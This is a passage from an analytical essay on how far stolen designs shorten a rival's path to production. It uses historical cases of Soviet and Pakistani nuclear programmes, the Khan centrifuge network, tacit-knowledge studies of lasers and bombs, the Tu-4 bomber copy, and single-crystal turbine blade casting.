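The ore was a withheld input, while plutonium was hard to make and nobody would have sold it. The lack of uranium did hold up the Soviet bomb in its early stages, as some historians say, but the dates suggest that it accounts for only a small part of the four years.

Kurchatov believed that the uranium from Germany saved a year. That is also the best available estimate of how long the ore policy might have delayed the Soviets if they had not found those stocks. They located the uranium in May and June 1945 and moved it to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, but the F-1 reactor did not start until December 1946. Turning the uranium into sufficiently pure metal took from June to November 1946, and the Moscow plant that made the graphite had to replace all its equipment. Unrestricted access to Congolese ore might have saved some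 months of searching, but the Soviets would still have had to purify the uranium and re-equip the graphite plant.

Ore is an even weaker explanation for the remaining 32 months. The production reactor's first load was 150 tons of uranium. Together with the 46 tons in F-1, that was still less than the uranium from Germany, and Oleynikov concludes that the German material was enough to start both reactors. The Soviet project spent those months building, running and repairing the production reactor, separating the plutonium and learning to make metal parts from it. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on the construction of the plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* attributes the speed and quality of such construction to Soviet citizens who had learned skilled trades after the Germans deported them for forced labour.

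The shortage may have harmed the project in ways these dates don't show. Mining took labour and machinery that the Soviets could have used elsewhere, and fear of running out presumably discouraged experiments that would have used up uranium. Even so, the shortage seems more likely to have delayed the first bomb by several months than by several years.

Ore soon stopped limiting the production of later bombs. The uranium supplied in 1948 would have filled the production reactor almost four times, and the 1950 supply more than twelve times. The limit was then the number of reactors and separation plants. The Soviets completed two more production reactors in 1950 and others in 1951 and 1952. They tested their second bomb in September 1951. The first production reactor took about two years to build and made plutonium for weapons until June 1987.

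## Looking for easier routes to the input: gas centrifuges

The third check is whether the thief has an easier way to make the input than the design's owner had, or will have one while still waiting for the input. The Soviet Union took four years to make the plutonium for its first bomb, and about six to get highly enriched uranium from a diffusion plant. Few other countries could have afforded either method. By the 1960s, a gas centrifuge plant no bigger than a school cafeteria could make enough uranium for a bomb each year.

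### From gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a rotor at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, engineers connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. A diffusion plant also has many stages, but pumping the gas through all its filters takes far more electricity.

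Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared a small centrifuge plant with the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. According to the passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year needed a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians and one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

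This compares a very large plant with a very small one, but even a modest diffusion plant would have been hard to hide. Reactors were also conspicuous. In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, judged the centrifuge slightly more attractive to a new nuclear power than the plutonium route that the Soviets had taken. Reactors were proven, but they needed more specialised equipment, more labour and more uranium.

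### The Union Carbide estimates

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges during the war, but the machines kept breaking down and General Groves stopped the work. Captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, including Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, later developed a shorter, simpler machine that ran reliably. Their success was hard to predict. A German who had worked at their institute told American intelligence that a colleague did not expect industry ever to use the method. After his release, Zippe briefed the AEC in Washington in 1957 and then reproduced the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia.

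According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, concluded in a secret report of February 1960 that a small clandestine plant would not be too difficult for other countries to build. The plant would need about 4 megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a gaseous diffusion plant. It would fit in a modest-sized building that outsiders would struggle to detect, especially in an industrial country.

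The report estimated how long countries at three levels of industrial development would take to produce highly enriched uranium. A second study, in 1964, revised the estimates and examined what difference some knowledge of American work would make.

| Level of industry | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate without American knowledge | 1964 estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
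| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt | 8 years, with help from an advanced country | Not possible | About 9 years, with technical advisers and imported equipment |

The last two columns amount to an estimate of how much stolen centrifuge secrets would help a country. The secrets would save an advanced country about three years and an intermediate one about two. A country with little industry would need the secrets as well as equipment and people from abroad.

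None of these times is shorter than the four years the Soviets took to make their plutonium. The centrifuge saved money and labour and was easier to conceal, so its main effect was to let more countries make the input at all. In the critical-path model, P might hardly change for a superpower, but it could fall to eight or nine years for a small country that could never have made the input otherwise.

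The estimates were also forecasts, because in 1960 Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges connected together. It regarded this as a plant design problem that engineers could solve, and its own engineers soon did. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people learned how to make every component, assembled a cascade and ran it at 80 percent efficiency within 15 months. The team had Zippe's design and the support of American industry, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast Egypt might have worked, but it does suggest that the cascade was less of an obstacle than it looked.

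### The agreement to keep centrifuges secret

The United States had already tried to deny centrifuges to Brazil, which asked in 1954 to buy three from a firm in West Germany. The wartime Allies still had authority over West German nuclear exports, and American officials blocked the sale. According to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), the machines had so little capacity that they would have taken many years to make enough uranium for a bomb. So the refusal can have done little to delay a Brazilian bomb, if Brazil wanted one.

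By 1960 gas centrifuges had improved, and West Germany and the Netherlands were developing them openly for civilian power. One AEC official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to follow. Another worried that an unfriendly country such as China might buy the technology on the open market. The AEC could classify its own research, but this would achieve little if the Germans published theirs.

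American officials therefore asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge work. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, doubted they could keep the secret, because an industrial country like Switzerland could develop the machines if it chose. But he thought the attempt was "worth trying". The Germans feared that secrecy would make it look as if they were working on a bomb. They agreed on condition that the talks stayed confidential, and were furious when details appeared in an American trade publication. In October 1960 a front-page story in *The New York Times* helped make the centrifuge's potential known around the world. That month West Germany announced its decision to classify the work, and the Dutch followed in early 1961.

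The four governments had what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement, and the Germans resisted American proposals to make it formal. In the United States, at least, few people had access to the secrets. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

British experts had pointed out a more basic weakness. Enough research was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges, which could still make uranium for bombs. AEC staff also recognised that classification could protect only the latest advances, and wanted controls on centrifuge exports and the uranium trade. Secrecy protected a commercial lead better than it protected the input to a weapon, because a government that wants a few bombs can use centrifuges that are too inefficient for commercial use.

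### Pakistan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium for power stations. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge blueprints from its plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them in its enrichment programme and built a secret plant at Kahuta.

Whereas the Soviet spies stole a bomb design, Khan stole the design of a machine for making the material. Building that machine required other inputs, including precisely made parts, special materials and machine tools, and Pakistan could not make most of them. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, write that Pakistan's weak industry left it unable to develop centrifuges without extensive help from abroad. Khan bought what he needed through a network of foreign businessmen and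 engineers, especially in Europe. Thirty years later, Pakistan's weapons programme still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that the theft helped much. In his 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he points out that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine with a single rotor, but dropped it for Khan's more complicated one and had to change all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while programmes that developed the simple machine on their own took an average of two.

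Those figures imply that the theft delayed Pakistan by four years. This is probably an overestimate, because many of the countries in the two-year average had stronger industries than Pakistan's. The 1964 Union Carbide study had put Pakistan in its lowest class, alongside Egypt and Peru. The theft delayed Pakistan only if its engineers could have finished the simple machine in less than six years, and the two assessments suggest opposite answers on whether they could. At the least, the case shows that a stolen design can lead a thief away from an easier route he might have found himself.

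### Iran and Libya

Khan's network later sold what it had learned. In 1987 Iran received centrifuge designs and sample machines. In 1994 and 1995 the network arranged to send Iran two containers of P1 centrifuges, a model Pakistan had replaced. By 1996 Iran had also received drawings of the improved P2. When international inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised the Dutch design, although the Iranians had modified it.

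Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium, nineteen years after it obtained the first design. It had suspended enrichment for about two of those years under agreements with Britain, France and Germany, but about seventeen years is still a long time for a country with drawings and samples. Montgomery attributes much of the delay to the drawings themselves. The Iranians knew that the P1 was a poor machine, but could not test the first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. They had also received used and broken parts, without the skill that would have helped them make good ones. Albright and Hinderstein view the purchase more favourably and say it let Iran skip many difficult research steps. These accounts could both be right if Iran saved time on research and then lost it in manufacturing.

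Libya tried to buy the whole process. In 1997 it ordered 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for another 200, and it later ordered 10,000 P2 machines, enough to make uranium for more than ten bombs a year. A P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Libya also ordered a workshop to make more. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received nearly all the drawings for a Chinese nuclear warhead.

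Libya thus had designs for a bomb and for the machine that makes its explosive, but it enriched no uranium for a weapon. One of the two sample P2s it received in 2000 lacked a coating needed to work with uranium gas. P2 parts began to arrive in December 2002. In October 2003, American and British intelligence arranged the seizure of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya aboard the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship. When Libya gave up its programme that December, it had no rotor tubes and could not assemble a single machine from the P2 parts.

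| Country | Centrifuge design obtained | Working enrichment | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Mid-1970s | Around the early 1980s, on Kemp's estimate of six years for the machine | Incomplete plans for a complicated machine; little industry to make the parts; rivalry with the plutonium programme |
| Iran | 1987 | April 2006 | Poor design and parts; slow start to home manufacture; suspension under diplomatic agreements |
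| Libya | 1997 | Never | Missing parts; weak industry and management; exposure of the supplier |

It is hard to say how much of Libya's failure was due to the missing parts. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical knowledge. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme mainly as a bargaining chip. But Albright and Hinderstein thought that if nobody had exposed the network, Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade. If they were right, the seizure and the pressure that followed prevented a Libyan enrichment plant. If Kemp is right about Libya's institutions, the parts might have gone unused.

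North Korea, another of Khan's customers, chose the better P2 design and quickly began making its own parts, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the purchase did not make that test happen sooner, although it probably enlarged the country's later stockpile.

### Why controls on parts leaked

A buyer who is refused a part doesn't have to make it himself if someone else will sell it. If the first supplier would have delivered in six months and another can deliver in a year, the refusal adds only six months to P, even if making the part at home would take four years. Governments had to close all the quick routes to cause a long delay, and for centrifuges there were a great many.

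One reason was that no single country or company made every part of a centrifuge, and many workshops could make a given part once they had the drawings. For the Libyan order, the network arranged production outside Pakistan, using experts, companies and workshops in several countries, and sent much of the equipment through Dubai. Each supplier could receive an order for a few parts without learning what they were for.

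Many of the goods, such as machine tools and furnaces, were also needed by ordinary factories everywhere, so governments could hardly forbid trade in them. The international control lists covered some dual-use equipment, but not necessarily what Libya bought for its workshop, mostly from Europe and particularly from or through Spain and Italy. This equipment was still good enough to make centrifuges, especially because the network supplied detailed instructions for almost every part.

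As the workshop illustrates, a country that cannot buy a finished rotor can also try to get around the controls by buying the material and machines to make one. These are less distinctive than the rotor, so export officials have less reason to stop them. Making the rotor takes longer than buying it and requires more skill, which Libya may well have lacked, so this route helps a competent thief far more than an incompetent one.

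Governments also failed to look for the right buyers. Lewis, a speaker at a Wilson Center event, argued that the programmes linked to Khan went undetected for so long because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts thought centrifuges too exotic for developing countries. Union Carbide had told the AEC otherwise in 1960, but its report was secret. But American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, Washington made only a half-hearted effort to stop Pakistan because it had other Cold War priorities.

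Purchases that get past controls can still reveal a programme. Khan's customers used the same parts, so learning what one was buying told investigators what to look for elsewhere. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and they tracked the cargo of the *BBC China* from the factory. But such evidence is unreliable when the goods are dual-use. An order for aluminium tubes was a good sign of North Korea's centrifuge programme, but Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for rockets.

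*A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises supply controls for overlooking how smugglers adapt, which leaves officials always reacting to the last method. That was true for most of the time the Khan network operated. But each new supplier was another party that could inform on the network, and the Libyan order had become so large that the network was hard to hide.

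### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, asked whether technology controls could have stopped past centrifuge programmes. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says his study covered the history of 21 programmes and the technical requirements of the machine. He drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and on once-secret American and British government studies.

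Kemp concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge of the 1960s stayed the same while ordinary workshops improved, until nearly every state could make one without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now muster. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a similar count from the same study, in which 13 of the 20 states that had built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Jenkins largely agrees with Kemp that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

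Kemp accepts that controls hinder the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other ways to make nuclear material, and he does not want to abolish them. They also force a state to develop the machines itself and spend time finding its own mistakes. In a few countries, such as Libya and perhaps Iraq, they can make existing weaknesses worse.

Kemp's history is strong evidence that an embargo on centrifuge parts need not stop a well-run programme. It is weaker evidence for his view that nearly all states could succeed. Italy and Sweden, two of his examples of independent development, had advanced industries, so their success is little evidence that a poor country could do the same, though the later improvement in common machine tools does support his view. Besides making a basic centrifuge, a bomb-maker must also run many of them together for long enough to collect the material.

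### The replies to Kemp

Specialists who studied the countries that secretly sought bombs reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on buying abroad. A 2010 Carnegie summary of a talk by Matthew Kroenig and David Albright similarly says that countries pursuing nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes without help.

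Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different countries. States with good engineers could often make centrifuges unaided, but most of them did not want a bomb. Several of the states that did want one had weak industries and tried to buy what they needed. Montgomery notes that those who seek assistance are often the least able to use it. An embargo therefore matters more against the typical black-market buyer than against the average country in Kemp's study, and an assessor needs to know which of these a given state resembles.

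Another objection is that very few countries have nuclear weapons, which would be odd if the hardest step had become easy. Kemp answers that most capable states are content to have the option of building them, and value their trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. This fits Sweden and Italy well. It also means that the small number of nuclear powers is weak evidence that technology controls work, because a state that never tried to build a bomb is no test of whether controls would have stopped it.

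Bad management explains some of the failed attempts. Montgomery cites research showing that most regimes built around one ruler seek nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they manage the projects badly. Libya fits this pattern. Kemp agrees that knowing how to run a research programme is still difficult, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how many countries would struggle with it.

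Even a temporary obstacle can be useful if governments use the time. Montgomery says warning signs from the network's dealings made it possible to negotiate while Iran's programme was still small and Libya had no working plant. He even calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for nonproliferation, because poor designs slowed the buyers while their purchases exposed them. That seems right for Libya, which gave up its programme before it could enrich uranium.

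It is harder to accept in the cases of Pakistan, which got its enriched uranium, and Iran. By 2014 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. In early 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, advanced models outnumbered those of the original design among the centrifuges enriching uranium at its declared sites. A negotiated limit on how many centrifuges a country runs does not remove its engineers' knowledge of how to build them.

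## Finding what the documents leave out: tacit knowledge

Libya and North Korea bought centrifuge technology from the same network, but North Korea was soon making its own parts while Libya could not assemble a centrifuge from the parts it had. Their engineers' existing skills may explain some of the difference. The fourth check is to ask what skills a thief would need beyond what the stolen files contain.

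Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts this tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, quotes Polanyi's summary that "we can know more than we can tell".

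### Copying a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The machine was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

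In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. Three separate searches turned up no more. He interviewed the laboratories' scientists at length, then visited five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the 12 transfers he traced involved someone moving for a long period. Contact with someone who had all the particulars was not enough if that person had never built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn this way that failed.

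Part of the trouble was that the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, assumed it had to machine the electrodes very precisely, and could not. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

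Other omissions were deliberate. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A spy who copies the internal files can get around this secrecy, but the files will not include details whose importance nobody had noticed.

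The study was small, and Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique was unusually well suited to his argument. Laboratories that could telephone an expert also had little reason to keep working from papers alone, so some of the failures may show only that asking was quicker. Laboratories could also eventually succeed without Origin's help. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a more complicated version.

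### MacKenzie and Spinardi on nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argued that designing a bomb depends on this kind of skill too. It begins with how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated the work. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. Some were purifying plutonium, which the laboratory had not originally expected to do, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had assumed would be simple.

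MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. Designers told them that a recruit with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know.

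Many of these witnesses wanted nuclear testing to continue, which gave them a reason to say that only experience can teach weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists did not claim their programs could replace it. But most of the designers had worked only on sophisticated weapons, so their experience is a less certain guide to a country's first bomb.

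The study then compares the early bomb programmes.

| Country | Start | First test | Contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None existed | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Very little | No evidence of it |

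Every later programme took longer than the American one, including the two that tried to copy it. This is weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because all of them also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record does not show how long the design work would have taken by itself.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closer to a fair test, because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material. It opened in 1952, and its staff could read the Los Alamos records. Its first two test bombs failed in 1953, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so despite these failures it might still have been able to copy an existing bomb from the records.

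MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known claim is that people can lose this skill. If everyone stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, the skill might die with the last designers, and their successors would have to reinvent the weapons. They made the same case in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. They expected reinvention to be easier than the first attempt, since everyone would know that a bomb was possible, the nuclear power industry would have kept some of the skills, and a country might settle for a crude weapon.

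So far there has been no test of such a long break. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, American laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to train a new generation after full nuclear tests ended. Their senior managers still say that confidence in the weapons rests on expert judgement. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. A thief who steals the records of a product discontinued long ago faces a similar difficulty, because he may be unable to hire anyone who remembers how to make it.

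### Britain after 1946

Britain is a hard test of the theory because it had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty British scientists had worked across the divisions of Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the scientists had left their written records behind under their agreement with the Americans. They wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to duplicate the American bomb without repeating all the work.

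It took them five years. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they had only patchy knowledge of how to make several of the parts, and nobody had worked on all of them. They had to repeat experiments whose numerical results had stayed in America. They also changed the design, because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. In November 1944 planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

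Dennis points out that Klaus Fuchs helped both Britain and the Soviet Union. He worked in Britain's programme until his arrest in 1950, while the Soviets had only the information he passed to them. If personal contact had been decisive, Britain should have finished sooner, but it took a year longer. However, Stalin gave his bomb top priority, while Britain had less to spend on producing fissile material and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much Fuchs's presence was worth, only that having experienced people did not guarantee speed.

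In the last year of the British programme, problems with both the design and the plutonium supply remained unsolved until shortly before the test. Better design knowledge might therefore have brought the test forward only slightly, because the plutonium supply would still have delayed it. The number of extra staff Britain needed is clearer evidence of missing skill than the test date. The Soviets also underestimated the work. When Yulii Khariton asked for 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

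### The Tu-4

A Soviet copy of an American bomber went much better. In 1944 three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, measured and drew the pieces, and kept another intact for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than three years after the first B-29 landed. Soviet factories built more than 800.

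Tupolev's engineers copied the B-29 without help from Boeing, which had designed it, and the work required a good deal of judgement. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in inch sizes, for example, while Soviet mills used millimetres, so the engineers had to choose the nearest suitable thickness for each part without making the aircraft too weak or too heavy.

The Soviets already had much of the necessary skill. Tupolev had been designing large aircraft since the 1920s. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s, and the Tu-4's engine was developed from that work rather than copied directly from the B-29's. Tupolev's engineers also had a complete B-29 to examine, so they could see how its parts fitted together and compare a doubtful part with the original instead of guessing what a drawing meant.

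Having a working device to copy does not guarantee that the copy will work, though. Collins heard from a British group that had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser. The copy failed, and the group gave up because they could not find out why.

Copying the bomber was not particularly quick either. Tupolev took just under two years from Stalin's order to the first flight, about as long as Boeing had taken from the order for its prototypes. But Tupolev's own four-engined bomber had yet to fly, and the Soviet Union probably could not have built an equally good aircraft of its own design by 1947.

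### Organisation and secrecy

Individual skill is of limited use if the people who have it can't work together. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that success in the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes depended on how the organisations spread and used knowledge, as well as on gathering the right information and experts. In her account, the large Soviet programme failed to integrate its work. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), concludes that such programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

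She found the same constraints in smaller efforts by South Africa and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who are not allowed to discuss their work learn less from one another. This particularly affects thieves, who have good reason to show the stolen documents to only a few colleagues, as the leaders of the Soviet bomb project did.

### Getting the missing skill

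A thief can hire someone who already has the skill. Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, at Berkeley and published papers on it, but the first people to build their own often could not get one working without one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, whom Dennis calls one of the outstanding experimental nuclear physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate. Sinovel hired Dejan Karabasevic for much the same reason, and chip makers have recruited their rivals' engineers. Hiring works best when a few people know the whole job. Britain's twenty or so veterans had belonged to a laboratory of thousands and had never done many of the jobs there.

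Someone without this tacit knowledge can also learn by trial and error, as Livermore did, or buy equipment that does the difficult part. When biologists first copied DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory often depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now it can buy a machine. Software can replace skill even more completely. Sinovel could run AMSC's control program without understanding every decision AMSC's engineers made in writing it.

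Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialised machinery and computer programs from abroad for its nuclear programme, and it had a relatively large technical workforce. But the programme, which began in the mid-1970s, still had not produced a bomb. This was partly because an Israeli air raid disabled a reactor in 1981. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite a shortage of skilled staff, which held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

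Since skill can be acquired in these ways, Dennis calls the lack of it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. It can delay a thief without making the theft less worthwhile. Suppose that designing a product takes four years without the theft and one year with it, and that obtaining the scarce input takes two years and can happen at the same time. The theft cuts the total from four years to two, saving two years. If the team must also spend two years learning a skill before it can finish the design, stolen or not, the totals become six years without the theft and three with it, and the theft saves three years. But if engineers would have learned the skill while doing their own design, only the thief needs the extra two years. The totals are then four and three years, and the theft saves one year.

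### The risk of a circular explanation

A lack of skill can explain almost any failure after the event. The British group whose laser did not work may have been missing tacit knowledge, or may have had a faulty component. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a related tension in Collins's work. Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that people have or lack, but elsewhere takes a constructivist view of science, in which scientists settle what counts as a sound result partly among themselves. Lasers and bombs mostly avoid this difficulty because it is usually clear whether they work, though people can still disagree about why one failed.

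MacKenzie and Spinardi tried to avoid circularity by deriving two predictions from their theory. Countries should find it hard to recreate the skill, and should end up with something different from the original even when they tried to copy it. The British bomb fits both predictions, but a shortage of plutonium and staff, together with a stricter view of safety, could also explain it. The case therefore does little to show whether their theory is better than the alternatives.

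The failures of Collins's intermediaries are better evidence. If laboratories had lacked only information, someone who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser should have been able to supply it. The theory of tacit knowledge predicts that he could not. Two reported failures are not many, but the prediction could have turned out wrong. An assessor needs similarly testable predictions about the thief, made before the outcome is known.

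### Signs to look for beforehand

Staff movements are among the easier signs to observe. The assessor can find out whether the thief has hired people who did the work themselves, how many of the necessary trades they cover, and how long they are likely to stay. Sinovel, for example, lost Karabasevic within months of hiring him.

The thief's earlier products show what he could do before the theft. The Soviet Union's record with large aircraft and licensed engines was a good reason in 1945 to expect it could copy a bomber. It had never built a nuclear reactor, so the same kind of evidence would have suggested a longer wait for plutonium. The most useful comparison is with a product only slightly less demanding than the stolen one, since success with much simpler goods, however many, is weak evidence that the thief can manage the new steps.

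Once production begins, a yield (the share of finished items that work) that rises from month to month suggests that the staff are learning, whereas one good item might be luck. One scientist told Collins that big lasers in other laboratories worked perhaps one day in five. Thieves don't publish their yields, but outsiders can estimate them roughly from scrap, customer returns and repeated orders for the same part. The yield a thief needs depends on what he wants. A yield low enough to bankrupt a commercial manufacturer may satisfy a government that needs only a few items and does not mind the cost.

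The owner of a design can also run a trial by giving the documents to competent outsiders who have never made the product and timing how long they take to make it. Union Carbide's small centrifuge team resembled such a trial, but it could draw on American industry. A trial would need to match the thief's circumstances more closely, including what his engineers have built before and whom they can ask for help.

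## Testing against lawful transfers: jet engines

Licensing a product to a foreign factory is close to such a trial. The licensee gets the drawings, and usually tooling, sample parts and visits from engineers who have already made the product. A thief rarely gets as much, so the time a licensee needs to make the product is a rough minimum for a thief with similar factories and staff. If a licensee needed ten years, an estimate of three years for such a thief is doubtful.

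Jet engines are a good test because the Soviet Union and China both bought Western engines lawfully, and China also tried to steal engine secrets. Lawful transfer is an imperfect comparison for theft, though. A licensee who can keep buying parts has less reason to learn to make them, and the licensor may sell only an old model while a spy goes after the newest.

### Making a turbine blade

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas makes the engine more efficient, and in modern engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloy in the turbine blades. The blades don't melt because cooler air flows through narrow passages inside them and a heat-resistant coating covers the outside.

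The metal's crystal structure matters too. Ordinary casting produces many small crystals, or grains, and a hot blade corrodes and weakens first at the boundaries between them. According to *Technology & Innovation in China* (Chandrashekar, Nagappa and Sundaresan, 2011), the American engine maker Pratt & Whitney first learned directional solidification, which grows the grains along the length of the blade so that few boundaries cross the direction of greatest stress. The company then learned to cast the whole blade as a single crystal with no boundaries. Single-crystal blades last longer under heat and repeated stress, resist corrosion better and can have thinner walls, according to Langston (2025).

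To cast a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry fills a ceramic mould with molten alloy in a furnace that is hotter at one end than the other, so that the metal solidifies gradually from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the bottom, called the pigtail, lets only one crystal grow into the blade. A ceramic core leaves a hollow for the cooling air. According to the lecture notes *Single-crystal turbine blades (GE/Pratt & Whitney)*, the maker checks wall thickness with a CAT scan, and the price of a blade is about $6,000. In *Investment Casting Innovations for Aerospace and Beyond*, McGrath and Mueller (2025), who work for the blade supplier Howmet, rank the process among the most complex kinds of casting. Even experienced foundries get flaws. *Advanced Solidification Processing of an Industrial Gas Turbine Engine Component* mentions stray grains and other defects that occasionally appeared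 in a blade already in regular production.

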